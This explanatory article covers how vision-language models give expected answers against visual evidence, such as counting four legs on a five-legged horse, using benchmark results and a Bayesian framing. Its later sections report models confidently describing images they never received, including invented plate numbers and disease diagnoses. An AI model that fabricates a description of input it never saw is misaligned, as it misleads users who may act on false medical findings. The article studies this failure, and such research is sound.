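# When AI systems report what they expect instead of what the input shows: vision models, reward models, graders, monitors and assistants

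## What it means for a prior to outweigh the evidence

AI systems learn from training what to expect, and they sometimes give the expected answer even when the input shows something else. For example, when shown a picture of a five-legged horse and asked how many legs it has, a vision-language model (a language model that also receives images) will often answer four. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) put questions like this to five leading models of the time, which counted correctly for only 2.5% of the five-legged mammals. Telling the model to look at the image does not reliably help. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was given an abnormal picture of a horse with the instruction "Consider only the image" and still answered 4.

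The *prior* is the answer a system would give before it takes the particular input into account, or the probability it assigns to each possible answer at that point. The *evidence* is the part of the input that should determine the output. Here that is the image; in other systems it is a question, an answer key or a log of actions. *Prior dominance* means that the output follows the prior even though the input clearly supports a different output or the instructions require one. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the visual case "training prior dominance" and distinguishes the *prior answer* (four) from the *grounded answer* that the image supports (five).

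A prior can make a system more accurate. Almost every horse has four legs, and a system that expects this will do better on the dim and cluttered photographs that people actually take. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in 1867 that human perception is also an unconscious inference, which combines what the senses deliver with what the perceiver already expects. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of the internal mechanisms of vision-language models, describes visual evidence overriding prior knowledge as more common than the reverse. Models can also follow the image when they should rely on prior knowledge. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, when Li and colleagues show a model a watermelon with a red rind, tell it to ignore the image, and ask what colour the outer shell of a watermelon is, the model answers red.

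### The systems and their evidence

A vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of numerical features, a small connecting network converts these into *visual tokens* that a language model can process, and the language model generates the answer. The language model has usually been trained on far more text than there are captioned images, so it already has strong expectations about horses when it processes a picture of one.

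A *reward model* gives an answer a numerical score, which developers use to train another model or to choose among its outputs. The reward model's evidence is the question and the answer. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, called the *base model*, and it may keep that model's preferences about wording or content regardless of the question.

A *grader*, often called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted to judge an output. It often receives a *reference answer*, which defines what counts as correct, but its own answer may differ. A *monitor* reads another model's actions or *chain of thought* (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts) and flags misconduct. Its expectations about what misconduct looks like can affect what it finds.

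An *activation verbaliser* is a language model that receives another model's *activations* and describes their content in words. Activations are the internal numerical states of a neural network as it processes an input. The verbaliser could produce a plausible description from general knowledge alone. An *assistant* answers users directly. Its *parametric knowledge*, the facts that training stored in its weights, stops at some date, but the conversation may contain evidence that the present date is later.

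### Bayes' rule with a weight on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far evidence should move a prior. Its odds form compares two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how much more probable one hypothesis is than the other before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a weight *a* on the second term then describes a system that makes too little or too much of the evidence:

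log posterior odds = log prior odds + *a* × log likelihood ratio

With *a* = 1 this is Bayes' rule. With *a* = 0 the system ignores the evidence altogether, and above 1 it overreacts.

In an invented example, a system must decide whether a picture of a horse shows four legs or five. The prior odds are 10,000 to 1 for four, and the image favours five by 1,000,000 to 1. In base-10 logarithms, with positive numbers favouring five, the prior contributes −4 and the evidence +6. At full weight the sum is +2, so the answer should be five, at 100 to 1. At half weight the evidence contributes only +3, the sum is −1, and the answer is four, at 10 to 1. The answer changes to five only when *a*, the weight on the evidence, exceeds 4/6, or about 0.67, so a system can give the image more than half its proper weight and still answer wrongly.

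| Illustrative case | Prior | Evidence | *a* | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image, full weight | −4 | +6 | 1 | +2 | five, 100 to 1 |
| Clear image, half weight | −4 | +6 | 0.5 | −1 | four, 10 to 1 |
| Clear image, exaggerated prior | −7 | +6 | 1 | −1 | four, 10 to 1 |
| Clear image, weak encoder | −4 | +3 | 1 | −1 | four, 10 to 1 |
| Blurred photograph, full weight | −4 | +2 | 1 | −2 | four, 100 to 1 |

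Following the prior is right in the case of the blurred photograph. The dark shape, which might be a fifth leg or a shadow, favours five legs by perhaps 100 to 1, but the prior favours four by 10,000 to 1, so a careful observer answers four.

In three rows of the table, the system gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence, but for different reasons. In one it discounts what it sees, in another it is far too certain of the usual count, and in the third the encoder passes on too little of the picture. The wrong answer alone is not enough to tell these causes apart, and separate experiments are needed to find out whether evidence gets lost on the way or arrives and goes unused. The weight *a* describes the system's behaviour and does not imply that a neural network computes this sum anywhere.

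A weight below 1 can also be appropriate. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) deliberately uses one in a forecasting system where a language model estimates how strongly each new item of information favours an outcome. When items depend on one another, simply summing them counts the same evidence several times, and a weight below 1 corrects for this. Ten copies of one news report, each favouring an outcome by 10 to 1, would together favour it by ten billion to 1. A weight of 0.1 reduces that to 10 to 1, the correct figure for a single report.

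People also depart from the rule. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research in which people tend to underweight both the evidence, which psychologists call conservatism, and the prior, which they call base-rate neglect. A fuller formula would therefore put a second weight, *b*, on the prior. The answer depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, because scaling both terms by the same factor never changes the sign of the sum. One weight is therefore enough to describe whether the prior outweighs the evidence, though it may misstate the system's confidence.

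How much weight a system gives to what it already believes can also vary with the form of the input. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Same Answer, Different Future* using coin tosses, where the correct prediction can be calculated exactly. An observer who starts with no view about the coin and has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses should predict heads with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses gives 0.5, and so do twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the first prediction to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51, so the current prediction does not show how firmly the observer holds it.

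In the experiment, nine open-weight models were given a set of tosses and then some new ones, and the change in their beliefs was used to calculate how many new tosses the old belief was worth. For 64 earlier tosses the figure should be 64. It ranged from 20 to 53 when the models had the full sequence of outcomes, and from 9 to 151 when they had only a summary of the counts. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the figure was between 58 and 67 with either kind of input. The experimenters set up these beliefs within the prompt, so they differ from long-standing expectations such as those about horses, but the results are a reason to treat *a* as describing one system on one kind of input rather than as a fixed property of a model.

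### When following the prior is an error

When the evidence is present and clear, an output that follows the prior against it is wrong. For the five-legged horse, "four" is the wrong answer because the question is about the legs in the picture. The correct count is still five even though no such horse ever lived and someone made the picture with an image editor.

When there is no evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the formula returns the prior whatever the weight. That is the right result for a question about the world, such as how many legs horses have. But if a model is asked to describe an attached picture and no picture is attached, the only answer the input supports is that there is nothing to describe. A detailed description can only come from the prior.

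Evidence that may be forged deserves less trust, so some resistance to it is reasonable. Suppose the question is now whether a real five-legged horse stood in front of the camera, and that one in every thousand pictures of four-legged horses has been edited to add a leg. However sharp the picture is, it is then at most 1,000 times as likely to show five legs if the horse really had five as if it had four. If the prior odds were 10,000 to 1 in favor of four, the odds still favor four by at least 10 to 1 after seeing the picture. Checking where the picture came from can raise the limit of 1,000.

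Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested for the same problem with text documents in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, each with a document containing the answer, and made versions of the documents with altered answers, such as a dose between a tenth and ten times its true value. They call it *prior bias* when a model's first answer is wrong and it still answers wrongly after seeing a correct document, and *context bias* when its first answer is right but it answers wrongly after seeing an incorrect one. Both need measuring, because a system that ignored every document would get full marks on a test containing only false ones.

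In that study, the models' errors came mostly from following the document when it was wrong. GPT-4o adopted the document's answer in 61% of the cases where only its own answer was right, and kept its own answer in 4% of the cases where only the document was right. The models tested are now old, and documents differ from images, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But two patterns fit the formula well. The models followed a document less often when its figure was further from their own answer and when they had given that answer a higher probability beforehand.

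Some tasks come with instructions that make the prior irrelevant. For example, a grader may be told to mark strictly against an answer key that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The answer "Canberra" is true but does not match the key. The grader has no probabilities to weigh, because the instruction has already set the standard. It may report that the key looks mistaken, but if it marks the answer as a match, it is doing a different task. In their coin experiments, Li and colleagues treat such cases as constraints, where an order to hold a probability fixed regardless of observations should count as much as infinitely many observations. An instruction can also rule out the evidence, as with the red watermelon, and then the prior is the correct answer.

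### How experiments separate the prior from the evidence

On most ordinary test questions, the prior and the evidence agree, so accuracy cannot show which of them produced the answer. Suppose that 99 of 100 pictures in a test show animals with the usual number of legs. A system that recognises the animal and gives its usual number of legs without counting will score 99%. A high score can therefore hide the failure. In *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 96.9% of the ordinary images and 47.5% of the edited versions.

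A *conflict test* makes the prior and the evidence point to different answers, so that the output shows which one the system relied on. *HoloCount* (2026), a set of counting tasks for vision-language models, is one example. The researchers write down an object, a part and its usual number (dog, legs, 4), generate pictures in which the number is typically off by one to three, and keep only those that a human checker finds unambiguous. Then they ask how many legs the dog in the image has. A system that relies on its prior will answer four, while one that counts will give the number shown. To test other systems in the same way, an experimenter can give a grader an answer key that contradicts common knowledge, or tell an assistant a date well after its training data ends.

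The result means something only if several conditions hold. The system must have the prior, so Vo and colleagues first tested unaltered images, on which all five models identified and counted everything correctly. The evidence must also be clear. In *CounterCount*, people who saw each edited image for a few seconds chose the right count 97.5% of the time, against 98.9% for ordinary images, so the edits barely made the task harder for them. Edited pictures may also look artificial, and a model might respond to that look instead of the changed attribute, so Wang and colleagues made both the ordinary and the edited pictures with the same image generator.

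For the same reason, the design rules of *Seeing is Believing* (2026), another test of this kind, forbid phrases such as "what is unusual about", which would warn the model before it looked. They also exclude answer options so implausible that a model could find the right one by elimination.

Alzahrani and colleagues classify an error as biased if the model gives the usual number, and as another error if it gives any other wrong number. If a model is just bad at counting, its errors should be spread across nearby numbers, so a concentration of errors on the usual number suggests that the prior is responsible. The distinction is clearer with fewer objects, because counting gets harder as the number of objects grows.

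A system that always followed the image would pass every conflict test of this sort, including the watermelon type of question, if no question required the prior. *Seeing or Knowing?* therefore uses a paired score. The model gets the same image and question twice, once with an instruction to use the image and once with an instruction to ignore it, and scores only if it answers both correctly. A model that always follows the image or always follows its prior scores zero. Before any training on the task, the six models that Li and colleagues tested answered an average of 14.7% of the pairs correctly.

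A *removal test* takes the evidence away and checks whether the output changes. It is easy to run because it needs no edited pictures, and it also shows what the model answers from its prior alone. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three models on 13 tasks about objects in space, running every task with and without the images. Many of the scores that held up without images came from models that gave nearly the same answer every time, and that answer happened to be common in the test. Such a score reflects the mix of answers in the test, but it would look like competence to anyone who saw only the run with images.

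If an output stays the same without the evidence, the evidence was not needed to produce it. That need not be a fault. For an ordinary horse, the prior and the picture both give four legs, so only a test in which they conflict shows which one the model follows. If the output does change without the evidence, the model may still be relying on its prior, since it might use the picture only to recognise a horse and then recall the number of legs. Equal accuracy with and without the evidence can also mislead. On one of the 13 tasks, all three models scored zero both with and without the images, which shows only that they could not do the task in either condition.

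## Vision models that report the usual count instead of the visible one

Counting suits a conflict test because familiar things have well-known numbers of parts, and anyone can check the answer against the picture. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern behind such tests to earlier research on visual question answering, in which models answer written questions about pictures. In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues introduced VQA-CP, a test that exposed models relying on which answers usually go with which questions. A year later Cadene and colleagues proposed RUBi, a training method that uses a question-only branch of the model to reduce this reliance.

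### How CounterCount works

Alzahrani and colleagues built *CounterCount* from 554 pairs of images. The images in each pair show the same subject against the same background and differ only in the number of one part. A giraffe with one head gets five, a car with four wheels gets six, and a gecko with four legs keeps only one. The pairs cover 379 subjects and 228 kinds of part in 17 categories, from mammals and birds to flags, logos and currency symbols. Some ordinary images appear in several pairs, so the set holds 1,003 different images.

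Google's image generator Nano-Banana made each ordinary picture and then edited it on instruction. People inspected every pair and had the generator try again until the picture was realistic and the changed part was clearly visible. Without this inspection, a model that counted correctly could be marked wrong, because image generators also tend to produce the usual number of parts. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five circles in its logo, it often drew the normal four. Wang and colleagues accepted only 110 of their 302 candidate pictures for counting, compared with about nine in ten for colour and shape, although they also rejected pictures for being ambiguous or of poor quality.

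Every question has the form "How many legs does this parrot have?" In the open-ended version, the model completes a sentence with the number. In the multiple-choice version, it picks from four options: the number shown, the usual number and two others generated by a fixed rule. For a parrot with four legs, the options are two, three, four and five. The researchers left out yes/no questions because vision-language models tend to answer yes.

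The human scores of 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the edited ones come from majority votes among 25 people per image, who had up to 25 seconds to look. All of them had first passed a trial of ten images, six of which were edited. A majority of screened people who have already seen edited images will be more reliable than one unprepared person, so the scores are better evidence that the images are clear than of how often an individual would make a mistake.

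Sixteen models took the same multiple-choice test with their reasoning modes switched off. On average, they answered correctly for 91.6% of the ordinary images and 49.5% of the edited ones. Random guessing would give 25%. On the open-ended version, the averages were 90.9% and 46.8%.

### Which wrong answers the models gave

On the edited images, the models gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time, so 77% of their errors were the usual count. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give the usual count in only a third of errors. Careless counting would spread the errors over nearby numbers, and a miscount by one would match the usual count only when the edit had changed the number by one.

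The models still gave the usual number for 39.3% of the edited images in the open-ended version, which offers no options, so the list of options did not cause those answers either.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images but below average on the edited ones, at 47.5%. The two strongest open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download) did better on the edited images, with Gemma-4-31B scoring 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only other closed model in the test, also scored lower than the best open ones.

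The results also vary widely between categories. Accuracy on edited images was 20% for insects and other crawling creatures and 29% for mythical creatures, but 78% for flags and for food, and 82% for housing. The models gave the usual count for 73% of the edited crawling creatures and only 9% of the edited buildings. This is likely in part because the priors differ in strength. Most cottages have one chimney, but some have three, whereas a spider with four legs contradicts the usual definition of a spider. The comparison is imperfect, though, because crawling creatures also have more legs to count and some of the edits remove legs.

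For currency symbols, however, the models were right on only 66% of the ordinary symbols and 54% of the edited ones. Since they often failed on the ordinary symbols too, their errors on the edited ones are weak evidence that they relied on priors.

Models gave the usual count more often when parts had been removed (64–67% of images) than when parts had been added (22–36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. Another possible reason is that a leg that isn't visible in an everyday photograph is usually hidden behind another leg, so a missing leg is weaker evidence of an unusual animal than an extra one (in Bayesian terms, it has a smaller likelihood ratio). The answers were still wrong, because the edited regions were in full view and people had no trouble with them.

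The picture alone seems to be enough to prompt the usual answer. When the researchers replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, and used similarly general words for the other subjects, accuracy hardly changed. But average accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name at the top of their images, for example "Adidas" above a shoe with an extra stripe.

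### Whether the models simply count badly

Vision-language models also miscount things that have no usual number, and do so more often when there are more of them. The low scores on edited images might therefore be due mostly to weak counting rather than priors.

Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of the counts small for this reason, and the smallest counts are the best evidence against the objection. If weak counting were the whole problem, the models should do best on images that show one of the parts or none, but their accuracy on those images was low. Most of these images had been edited to remove something, and the models often reported parts that were no longer there. Counting one leg is about as easy as counting gets, so something other than weak counting must explain why the models answered four.

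Vo and colleagues also tested Moondream-2B, a small model trained to count by marking the position of each object it finds. They had it mark the legs in their pictures of animals with an extra leg and took the number of marks as its answer. It was right 74.4% of the time, while the five leading models in their study averaged 2.1%. The extra legs were therefore visible enough for a far smaller model to find. Marking positions may help because a remembered "four" does not translate directly into a list of positions.

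The errors are also stable. When the same researchers asked o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet every question five times, the most common answer to each question made up about 93% of the responses on average. Noisy counting would produce different wrong numbers across attempts.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) also uses repeated attempts, but draws a stronger conclusion from them. In three models, the chance of at least one correct answer was 15–22 percentage points higher with eight sampled answers than with one. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models perceive the correct answer but their language priors suppress it. However, extra attempts also help a model that is guessing, especially when a question has few possible answers, so the increase alone does not show that the models saw the change.

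Another experiment by Vo and colleagues shows that the objection is partly right. They asked a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, to tell animals with five legs from animals with four. It scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal. They then asked it to tell five plain rectangles from four, where no common knowledge favours either answer, and it scored 65.5%. Removing the prior helped, but the model was still bad at counting the rectangles. The image encoder's output contained the information needed for both tasks, since a simple classifier trained on it separated the animals 95.3% of the time and the rectangles 99.4%. The language part of this model has only half a billion parameters, so larger models may count plain shapes much better.

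The objection is strongest for high counts. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on edited images fell from 69% when the image showed two of the part being counted to 20% when it showed seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall this way, but there the models could recall the answer. In *How AI Counts Things*, a Synth Sentience blog post, four reasoning models each judged the same six quantities of dots forty times. GPT-5.5 was right every time. The other three gave scattered answers that were often too low, and since dots have no usual number, these were counting errors.

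Even at high counts, the wrong answers often follow the prior. All five models in the study by Vo and colleagues answered 32 when shown a chessboard with 31 pieces. Poor counting and a strong prior may both contribute. A model that cannot count the pieces reliably has only weak evidence, so Bayes' rule favours the number it knows. A wrong answer about 31 chess pieces is therefore weaker evidence of prior dominance than a wrong answer about a three-legged chicken.

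### What two other benchmarks add

Vo and colleagues' benchmark covers seven kinds of picture: animals with an extra leg, car and shoe logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The researchers drew the last five kinds with code, so image-generator artefacts cannot explain the errors on those. The five models averaged 17.05% accuracy and gave the expected wrong answer 75.7% of the time. They did worst on animals (2.1%) and on counting the rows and columns of game boards (2.3%), and better on chess pieces (26.3%).

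About half of the illusions were in their original form, for which the well-known answer is correct, and each question had only two possible answers. The average of 50.9% on this task is therefore not very informative. Without this task, the overall average falls to about 11% across the other six. Models were right on 78.0% of the original illusions but only 23.7% of the altered ones, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

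In the patterned grids, the number of circles or tally marks in each cell follows a rule, and one cell breaks it. When asked about that cell, the models gave the number that fit the rule 43.5% of the time. The researchers invented these grids, so the models cannot have memorised them. The expectation came from the surrounding cells, which are part of the input, so these errors resemble prior dominance but are not an instance of it.

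Vo and colleagues also asked the models yes/no questions, such as whether an animal had four legs, about all the subjects. Accuracy was 100% on the original pictures and 25.1% on the altered ones. The correct answer to every question about an altered picture was no, so the models' general tendency to answer yes may explain some of the drop. The size of the altered detail may also matter. The models did worse on car logos, which take up a small part of the picture, than on shoe logos (0.4% against 17.6%). But enlarging all the images from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%.

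People make the same kind of mistake when they see a picture only briefly. In a study with 78 participants, those who saw an animal for 0.2 seconds counted the legs correctly in half of the altered pictures, and about a third of their answers were the usual number. With two seconds, participants were right 93.8% of the time and gave the usual number 5% of the time. Each person judged only five altered pictures, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the change fits the idea that people rely more on prior expectations when the evidence is poor.

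Sun and colleagues' benchmark, PriVE-Bench, extends the test beyond counting. It has 1,469 edited examples in five areas, and the table shows the averages for eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Area in PriVE-Bench | Correct, ordinary images | Correct, edited images | Usual answer, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% |
| Fashion logos and patterns | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% |
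| Presence of an expected part | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Common objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% |

Accuracy drops most on counting. In the brain scans, the researchers replaced a tumour's pixels with those from another type of MRI scan of the same patient, so that the tumour no longer matched the tissue around it. The models were right on barely half of the unedited scans, which makes their errors on the edited ones hard to interpret. GPT-5 did better on edited common objects (85.1%) than on ordinary ones (72.6%), so the conflict does not always lower accuracy.

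PriVE-Bench's prompts draw attention to what is usual before they ask about the picture, which probably raises error rates. A model that gives the usual answer may be following the prompt as much as its training. Sun and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test for this reason, and its figures should not be read as error rates for ordinary use.

These design differences make it risky to compare scores between benchmarks. The higher score in *CounterCount* (49.5%, against 17.05% in Vo and colleagues) does not show that models improved between the two studies. *CounterCount* tested newer models, but it also offered four answer options, used mostly small counts and often changed a number by more than one.

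The three studies also disagree about larger models. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on edited images rose with size within most open-weight families but fell within Gemma-3. Sun and colleagues also found that Gemma-3 did worse with size, scoring 39.7% with 12 billion parameters and 30.5% with 27 billion, while the larger Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models did better than the smaller ones. Vo and colleagues compared older families and found that the larger models were more biased. The larger Pixtral model gave the expected wrong answer 72% of the time, against 59% for the smaller one, and the figures for Qwen2.5-VL were 68% and 53%. Larger models may both pick up more from the image and have memorized more, and which of the two matters more seems to vary by family.

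### Where newer models stand

Progress up to 2025 was uneven. GPT-5 scored 30.7% on the benchmark by Vo and colleagues, well above the 17.05% average of the five earlier models. Much of that gain came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%. On animals with an extra leg, it was right only 4.8% of the time. Grok-4, also from 2025, scored 17.7% overall.

The newest closed models with *CounterCount* scores, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, came out in June and July 2026. Sonnet 5 still got more than half of the edited images wrong, although it might have done somewhat better with reasoning on. None of the three benchmark papers covers a model released since autumn 2026, so they don't show how well the current leading models do.

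Informal tests suggest that some recent models have better vision in general. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many of a journalist's image tasks, while Google's Gemini models could not. However, the tasks did not test images that conflict with what a model would expect, and a model with good vision can still give the usual answer.

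A picture of a hand with six digits comes closer to a conflict test. In user reports in AGI Friday's newsletter post *Fable Falls On Its Face*, Fable 5 counted the fingers correctly at every effort level, and Claude Opus 5 described each of the six digits in turn. In another AGI Friday report, a model called Sol miscounted the same hand three times in a row, but corrected itself each time when told to count systematically. One picture is very little evidence, and this one is unusually easy to recognise as abnormal. Image generators are notorious for drawing hands with too many fingers, and Opus 5 called the extra digit a classic artefact of AI images. A model that has learned to expect extra fingers could do well here and still miss a horse's fifth leg.

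## Vision models that describe images they were never given

A removal test withholds the picture instead of editing it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran such tests at Stanford University on leading models of late 2025. When they asked for a licence plate number without attaching a photograph, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was a Texas plate, BYR 3342.

They call it a *mirage* when a model describes visual input it never received and gives no hint of doubt. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model working on a real task adds false details, such as an invented citation in an essay. In a mirage, the model is wrong from the start about what the user sent.

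### How often models described a missing image

The main test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, bird photographs and circuit diagrams. The researchers sent each question as plain text through the API, the interface that developers use to build a model into their own software. They gave no other instructions and did not mention that the image was missing, but they added "Answer based on the image." to the few questions that also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon. GPT-5 then checked every response for any mention of a missing image or any uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of responses with neither.

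The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The descriptions were specific and varied between models. For the same missing image of a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a missing image of a crowd.

The prompt made a large difference. When Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Evaluators often include this instruction because it improves answers when there is an image. Models pointed out missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the API, but not when the message contained a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". That line is false, so the prompt partly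 caused those mirages.

A judge that reads only the response can also overcount mirages. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 responses to blank or unrelated images. The judge labelled 49% of the responses as mirages, compared with 25% for the human labellers. Most of the excess came from unrelated images, where the judge often counted an honest description of the image as a mirage. The judge and the human labellers largely agreed on blank images, so the Phantom-0 rates, which involve no images, are probably less inflated.

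Later models still had the problem in mid-2026. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with a black image or a real image unrelated to the question. Claude Opus 4.8 answered without objection in 76% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 97%. (The published rates, 57.3% and 72.6%, are lower because they also count the quarter of inputs that had the right image, so they cannot exceed 75%.) The judge again read only the responses, so these figures are probably too high.

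The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* links the problem to better language skills, because newer versions in the Stanford study tended to have higher rates than older ones. Size alone does not raise the rate. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, Ahmed and colleagues measured rates of 45% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 39% for the 32-billion model and 28% for the 72-billion model.

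### Why missing scans produce diagnoses of disease

To see what the models invent in medical cases, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. They repeated each request 200 times, each time falsely stating that there was one attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common individual results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

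Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that a model without an image answers as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

P(answer | question, no image) = sum over possible images of P(image | question) × P(answer | question, image)

Images tend to enter training collections because they show something noteworthy. If, hypothetically, 70% of the mole pictures in a model's training data showed melanoma, the model would diagnose melanoma in about 70% of cases where the picture was missing. Most moles are harmless, but the model's prior would reflect published images rather than patients. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare mirages with training data, so this explanation is a conjecture. The wording of the request may also contribute, since people who ask for a diagnosis of "my" mole often have a reason to worry about it.

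The skew matters because images do go missing. An upload can fail, or one program can drop the file before passing the question to another. The user then receives a report that looks like any other, and may seek urgent treatment for a disease that no scan has shown. A mirage can also give the user false reassurance. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a missing chest X-ray, stating that there was no acute abnormality.

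### Benchmark scores without the images

The same models answered many benchmark questions correctly without images. Asadi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six image and video benchmarks. On average, the models were 70–80% as accurate without images as with them. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest for medical ones.

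Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, has 430 yes/no questions in the version the study used, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 75% with images would therefore keep two thirds of its score without them just by guessing.

The study also gives exact counts for three models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine) and MMMU-Pro (college subjects). The last column shows accuracy with images after B-Clean, a procedure that removes questions that any of the three models answered correctly without the image.

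| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
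| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

In these counts, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images on MicroVQA (36.7 points) than it scored without them (32.1%), and the gain was also slightly larger on MedXpertQA-MM. These results are exceptions to the statement by Asadi and colleagues that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the three models with images on all three benchmarks and the worst without them, so its lead must come from the images.

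ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On the held-out test, it outscored every leading vision model and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The text model had studied this benchmark's questions in advance and the radiologists had not, so the result is stronger evidence of regularities in the questions than of anyone's ability to read an X-ray.

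How much accuracy models keep without images depends heavily on the subject. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, average accuracy was 41% without images and 43% with them. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, it was 12% without images and 89% with them. The researchers limited the length of answers, which may have lowered scores on the hard medical questions even with images, but the limit cannot explain the contrast with documents.

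### Giveaway questions or imagined pictures

One explanation for the high scores is that models can get the answers from the questions alone. The wrong options may be implausible, one diagnosis may be far more common than the others, or the test questions may have leaked into the training data. The text-only X-ray model shows that such cues can be enough for a top score. In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro answered more accurately without images when it was told which benchmark the questions came from, which suggests that it had learned something about the test.

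Giveaway questions could also teach a model to ignore images. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it by exactly

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If a yes/no question leaves the answer at 50–50 and the image settles it, the difference is 1 bit. If the question alone makes "yes" 90% likely, it is only 0.47 bits, so training does less to penalise a model for not looking.

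The other explanation is that the model behaves as if it had seen an image. Questions that give away their answers cannot explain the Phantom-0 responses, because nothing in the question hints at a plate number. The two explanations are harder to tell apart on multiple-choice benchmarks, because a model can pick an answer from the text and then describe an image that matches it.

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks in the table than when it was not told. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with the notice in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. The question text was identical in both conditions, so cues in the text cannot by themselves explain the difference. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from obvious clues, whereas a model that assumes an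 image is present also draws on patterns it would not otherwise use.

The drop does not show that the model forms anything like a picture. The added instruction also asked for a reason, and a request to guess may lead to less careful answers. The test covered only one model. A better comparison would be to tell the model that the image is missing and still ask for its most careful answer. Even so, the result means that benchmark designers who look for giveaway questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

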